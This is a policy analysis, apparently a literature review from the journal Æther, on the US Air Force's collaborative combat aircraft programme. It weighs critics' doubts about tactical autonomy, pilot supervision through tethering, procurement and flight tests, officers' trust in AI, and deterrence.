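Browne and colleagues sometimes claim only that tactical autonomy is unrealistic in the near term, but elsewhere they call the three problems "core limitations" of the technology, which time and money may never overcome. They support this stronger claim with the history of AI, in which early successes in controlled settings have repeatedly led to disappointment. IBM's Watson, for example, beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then put more than $4 billion into using it in healthcare, but sold the business in 2022 for a fraction of that.

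They consider driverless cars an even closer parallel. Companies had spent over $100 billion since 2010, yet according to the article, firms like Waymo and Cruise had not successfully deployed fully autonomous vehicles. This was wrong when published, because Waymo had opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2026 it was carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. The comparison still has some force. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, and Waymo operates in areas it has mapped in advance, among drivers who mostly follow the rules and are not trying to destroy its cars.

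Waymo's progress mainly concerns perception. It shows that the problem was tractable despite a long record of failure, at least on city streets where a company can collect data every day. The work on hospital images shows that distribution shift is also tractable where there is plenty of varied data. Neither advance shows how to prepare software for an enemy the Air Force has not yet fought. There has been the least progress on adversarial vulnerability. The newer radar-image models are still easy to mislead. Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible, but they expect it to need significant design changes.

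The evidence therefore supports the officers' doubts about the near term much better than their claim of permanent limits. They themselves accept that further research may yet reveal effective uses for tactical autonomy in combat, but they dismiss the Air Force's fallback of tethering the aircraft to a nearby crewed fighter.

### What they recommend

Browne and colleagues first want an autonomous system to pass tests before it leaves research and development. The system would have to perceive a contested environment, work despite limited data and withstand an enemy's attempts to fool it. A programme that gave the software its opponent's position would fail, however well the software flew. Simulations and scripted demonstrations would not be enough, and the people who would fly alongside the system would help judge the results. This is the strongest of their proposals because it doesn't require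 anyone to settle in advance how capable AI can become.

The officers also object to starting with air-to-air combat. They would develop uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft further before attempting anything harder, because these already exist in large numbers and do many of the things a combat aircraft will have to do, such as taking off, cruising and landing. They compare the Air Force's plan to leap ahead with the Navy's littoral combat ship, which depended on immature technology. The Navy asked to start retiring the ships when some were less than three years old.

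Their second recommendation is to buy only as many early collaborative combat aircraft as the service needs for experiments. These aircraft would still require human oversight, and the Air Force should not treat buying them as a commitment to highly autonomous ones. A large early purchase would tie officers' careers and companies' profits to the programme, making it hard to stop. If the aircraft do well, they reason, the service can always buy more. But Layton warns that new factories would come too late in a major war, so the service might not be able to get more in time. A small fleet limits the waste if autonomy fails, but it could leave the Air Force short of aircraft if autonomy works and war comes early, a risk the article does not discuss.

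Finally, they recommend spreading investment across several technologies so that the service has an alternative if one fails. Research on autonomy would continue, but priority would go to datalinks, better controls for people directing robotic aircraft, several methods of controlling those aircraft at short and long range, new weapons, and advanced stealth fighters with better sensors. The fighters are the expensive part of this list and would compete for money with the large uncrewed fleet that other authors in Æther wanted. The datalinks and controls would be useful in either case, because uncrewed aircraft that cannot yet fight alone will need people to direct them.

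## Human supervision and deterrence: the points in dispute

The Air Force intends to keep people in charge of its collaborative combat aircraft through tethering, in which a pilot in a crewed fighter will direct several of them over a communications link. Browne and colleagues think tethering gives up the independence that made autonomous aircraft attractive and creates new problems for the pilot. It could also weaken deterrence, because an enemy that can cut the aircraft off from their controller has less reason to fear them.

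### The case against tethering

In early 2023, according to Browne and colleagues, senior leaders wanted aircraft that could fight "untethered", since an enemy would disrupt the radio links. By late 2024 they insisted on line-of-sight communications. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that aircraft that lost contact would return to base by default, "which takes them out of the fight". The four officers call this a forced retreat that the service never openly explained. They probably overstate the change. The 2023 news story they cite was headlined "Air Force Preparing for 'Tethered' and 'Untethered' CCA Drone Operations", so the service was already considering both.

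The officers' basic objection still holds. An autonomous aircraft would be most valuable where communications fail, but a tethered one goes home when it loses contact. Supervising it also takes up the pilot's attention during a fight. Researchers have explored the advantages of robotic wingmen in simulators, but those wingmen were given perfect information about the battle. Real ones would make mistakes, so the pilot would have to watch them more closely. The officers also ask how many of the studies behind the Air Force's plans assumed untethered aircraft, or tethered ones that never misread a situation. They give no count, but any study that did would be a poor reason to buy the aircraft now on order.

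The controlling fighter also becomes the obvious target. Suppose one pilot controls four uncrewed aircraft, which leave the fight if they lose contact. Shooting down the fighter then removes all five aircraft from the fight. If the enemy values every aircraft equally, it would rather shoot at an uncrewed aircraft only if the fighter is more than five times as hard to hit. For example, if a missile has a 50 per cent chance of hitting an uncrewed aircraft, its chance of hitting the fighter would have to be below 10 per cent. The enemy could also remove the four uncrewed aircraft by jamming their link to the fighter, without firing at any of them.

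Stealth and distance would give the fighter some of that protection, and a second fighter could act as a backup. If two pilots each control four aircraft and either can take over the other's, losing one fighter removes only that fighter from the formation. But this adds to the workload, because the surviving pilot then has eight aircraft to supervise. Browne and colleagues say the Air Force has not studied these trade-offs enough, including how the network's design would affect enemy tactics.

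### What supervision demands of the pilot

The best case for teaming comes from Major Greg Search, who in autumn 2025 became the first Air Force pilot to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, General Atomics' FQ-42A. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) compares the job to handling a dog. When the autonomy software first flew one of these aircraft, it had to hold a set speed and altitude within a defined area and decide which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

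Supervision worked in that case, but under favorable conditions. A test pilot watched a single aircraft, with an expert on call, during a task that Search says an ordinary autopilot could do easily.

He nevertheless wants pilots to stop treating every surprise as a fault. If one corner of a patrol area closes, for example, a person might fly along the new boundary while the software cuts the corner and covers more ground. A pilot who overrules everything unexpected loses the benefit of software that can improvise, and Search thinks the Air Force might as well buy remote-controlled drones or more missiles in that case. Air Combat Command, which prepares the service's fighter units for war, has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for the new aircraft, but Search says there is still no guidance on how to tell whether a surprising machine is "smart or broken". If he is right, the Air Force's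 2025 doctrine note on AI did not provide that guidance, although it covers human-machine teaming.

Search proposes a manual based on probabilities. Simulations would show how reliable the software is at each task, and operators would compare the day's conditions with those in its training. Such methods are called uncertainty quantification, the subject of a 2023 article in Æther's sister journal. They would help most in familiar conditions. The classifiers trained on hospital images estimated their own reliability less accurately on an unfamiliar task, which is when a pilot would most need a warning. Search acknowledges part of this problem, since he tells operators to ask whether the sensor data in training matched the quality of the data on a live mission.

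He says the number of aircraft one person can manage depends on the work. Someone landing an aircraft with a joystick can manage one, and someone overseeing patrols in fixed areas could perhaps manage hundreds. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might have time for one instruction every five minutes. If the pilot had four uncrewed aircraft that each needed separate instructions, each would get one every 20 minutes and, at 600 miles an hour, would fly 200 miles between them.

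A fighter pilot in combat can therefore give only general orders, and the uncrewed aircraft must work out the details. Search expects the software eventually to handle everything from starting the engine to returning to base, except choosing targets and firing weapons. Reserving those decisions for a person is an important safeguard, but it does not solve the perception problem. If the uncrewed aircraft is far ahead, the pilot may have to rely on its sensors and software when approving a target.

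Search also mentions controllers in tanker aircraft or on the ground, who would have more attention to spare. The enemy would then gain less by shooting down the fighter. But those controllers would often be farther away and depend on longer links.

### What the Air Force has tested and bought

The FQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and its competitor, Anduril's FQ-44A, in October, according to TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*. By June 2026 the Air Force had ordered both into production. It announced in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* that it would buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and still intended to field about 1,000. The Pentagon asked Congress for $996.5 million for the programme in the 2027 financial year, plus $150 million for advance procurement.

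The Air Force's order for more than 150 aircraft seems too large to count as the small experimental purchase that Browne and colleagues recommended. The Air Force also ordered the aircraft before choosing the software that will fly their missions. It contracted six companies for the software and funded three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, for the first of two six-month competitive phases. After that phase it will evaluate their progress and make a second round of awards, and it plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

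The software contracts address some of the officers' concerns. The US Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a company delivers a combat capability that fits operators' needs and feedback. This gives operators some of the influence Browne and colleagues wanted for them, though after production has begun. A government-owned standard also lets the service move software between aircraft types, so it could replace a disappointing program without scrapping the aircraft. If no program proves good enough, the service will still own many jets that need close supervision.

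The flight tests have moved quickly. In *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, Stassis (2026) describes a pilot acting as an airborne "quarterback" who gave an uncrewed aircraft high-level instructions from the cockpit. F-22s will be the Air Force's first airborne controllers, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026). Soon after the flight, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several of the uncrewed aircraft in formation and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

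The FQ-44A also fired an AIM-120 medium-range air-to-air missile in July 2026, and the FQ-42A fired one in November. Both shot at digital targets over the Mojave Desert, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The FQ-42A launched its missile from an internal bay, which helps keep the aircraft hard to detect on radar. Earlier flights with inert weapons had checked that the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely, according to an Air Force release quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). Following commands precisely is essential for tethering, but it is not evidence that the software can interpret a confusing battle.

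A Navy test in late 2025 came closer to tactical autonomy. Hivemind flew two BQM-177A target drones, which defended patrol areas against adversaries trying to get past them (Shield AI, 2026). The adversaries and the F-18 on the drones' side were simulated. Turkey's Kızılelma, a similar uncrewed jet, has gone a step further by shooting down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile, though it was a practice target that did not fight back.

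As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an American collaborative combat aircraft using its own sensors to find and identify an opponent that was trying to hide or deceive it. The objection about perception therefore stands, though the Air Force may have done such tests in secret. Both types are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December, but a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would release only "limited details" afterwards. The F-22 flight shows that a fighter pilot can direct one uncrewed aircraft, but not that a pilot can manage the harder task of directing four in a battle where the enemy is jamming the links.

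### How far officers trust AI

Even reliable software is of little use if officers refuse to rely on it. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology, and rated their trust in the technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, its autonomy and the casualties it caused, to estimate how much each one affected trust.

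The officers rated their trust in fully autonomous systems at 0.59 on average, on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). They rated systems that shared control with a person at 0.68, and also preferred these to systems that a person operated manually. Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. Precision mattered about as much as autonomy, with trust rising from 0.59 for the least precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Civilian deaths mattered most, and trust dropped to 0.47 at the highest level of deaths. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had also adopted the technology made little difference.

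These results support shared control, though less strongly than some of the officers' comments do. One officer wrote, "I distrust autonomous systems that lack human oversight." But shared control scored only about a third of a point higher than full autonomy on the original five-point scale, and fully autonomous systems still scored above the midpoint.

Lushenko presents the experiment as a study of strategic decisions, but its scenarios describe technology used on the ground, in the air or in space, sometimes for strikes. The scenarios are therefore more relevant to uncrewed wingmen than the article's title suggests. However, the respondents were mostly aged 36 to 55 and read about hypothetical systems. A fighter pilot might react differently to a real system that had just turned the wrong way.

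Trust is also a poor predictor of how well a team will perform. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Officers might get poor results from shared control even if they prefer it to full autonomy.

### Would autonomous aircraft deter an attack?

The Air Force expects its teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft to be "a powerful deterrent" that would show adversaries "the futility of challenging U.S. airpower". This would be deterrence by denial, which works by convincing the enemy that an attack would fail.

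Æther's specialists on deterrence and space offer little help in judging it. The ten propositions on nuclear deterrence that Miller, Boehlefeld and Forsyth published in 2023 are not about AI, and neither is Lowther and Cimbala's article that year on New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In a 2025 issue, Wannes Verstraete recommends that NATO add nuclear-armed cruise missiles to the bombs its fighters already carry in Europe. Verstraete also expects "emerging and disruptive technologies" to provide useful non-nuclear capabilities, but does not single out AI in the proposals. Sophia Chang's article in the same issue supports norms of behaviour for armed conflict in space, and the editor's summary of it does not mention AI. The issue also includes a review of *Unknowable Minds*, Mark Bailey's book on the philosophy of AI and autonomous weapons.

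The argument for deterrence therefore has to come from the journal's articles on airpower. Grieco and Bremer's plan for defending Taiwan depends on thousands of drones, so that an invader could not win by destroying a few expensive aircraft in the first days. The Air Force's programme is a weaker version of this idea because, although its jets are much more capable than small drones, it will have only about 150 of them by 2030.

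Having many aircraft protects a force against individual losses but not against a flaw they all share. Copying the same software to every aircraft, one of the attractions of autonomy, makes such a flaw more likely. Suppose an air force has 100 uncrewed aircraft, each with a 30 per cent chance of failing in combat. If the failures are independent, about 70 aircraft will work, and almost certainly more than 55. If a single shared flaw causes all the failures, there is a 70 per cent chance that all 100 will work and a 30 per cent chance that none will. Both forces would average 70 working aircraft, but an attacker might gamble on the second one failing.

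An attacker who had discovered the flaw would be taking little risk. Deterrence depends on what the enemy believes, so a defective force can deter for as long as the enemy overestimates it. The danger is greatest when the enemy knows about the defect and the defender does not, because the defender will then rely on aircraft that have no deterrent effect. Testing the aircraft against opponents who are really trying to defeat them would make this less likely. Publishing some of the results could also strengthen deterrence, though it would risk revealing how the aircraft work.

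Using software from several companies would reduce the risk of a shared failure. The attack that beat KataGo, for example, rarely worked against other Go programs. The Air Force can license software from any of its six suppliers over the next six years. Choosing one main supplier in 2027 would simplify training and maintenance but expose more of the fleet to the same mistake.

With tethering, the pilot may notice that the software has gone wrong, but the communications link becomes another thing that can fail for every aircraft at once. Much also depends on what the United States gives up to pay for the uncrewed aircraft. If they supplement crewed fighters and missiles that could stop an attack on their own, an enemy who learns how to defeat the software still faces those fighters and missiles. If the Air Force cuts them because it is counting on autonomy, that enemy could conclude that an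 attack would succeed.
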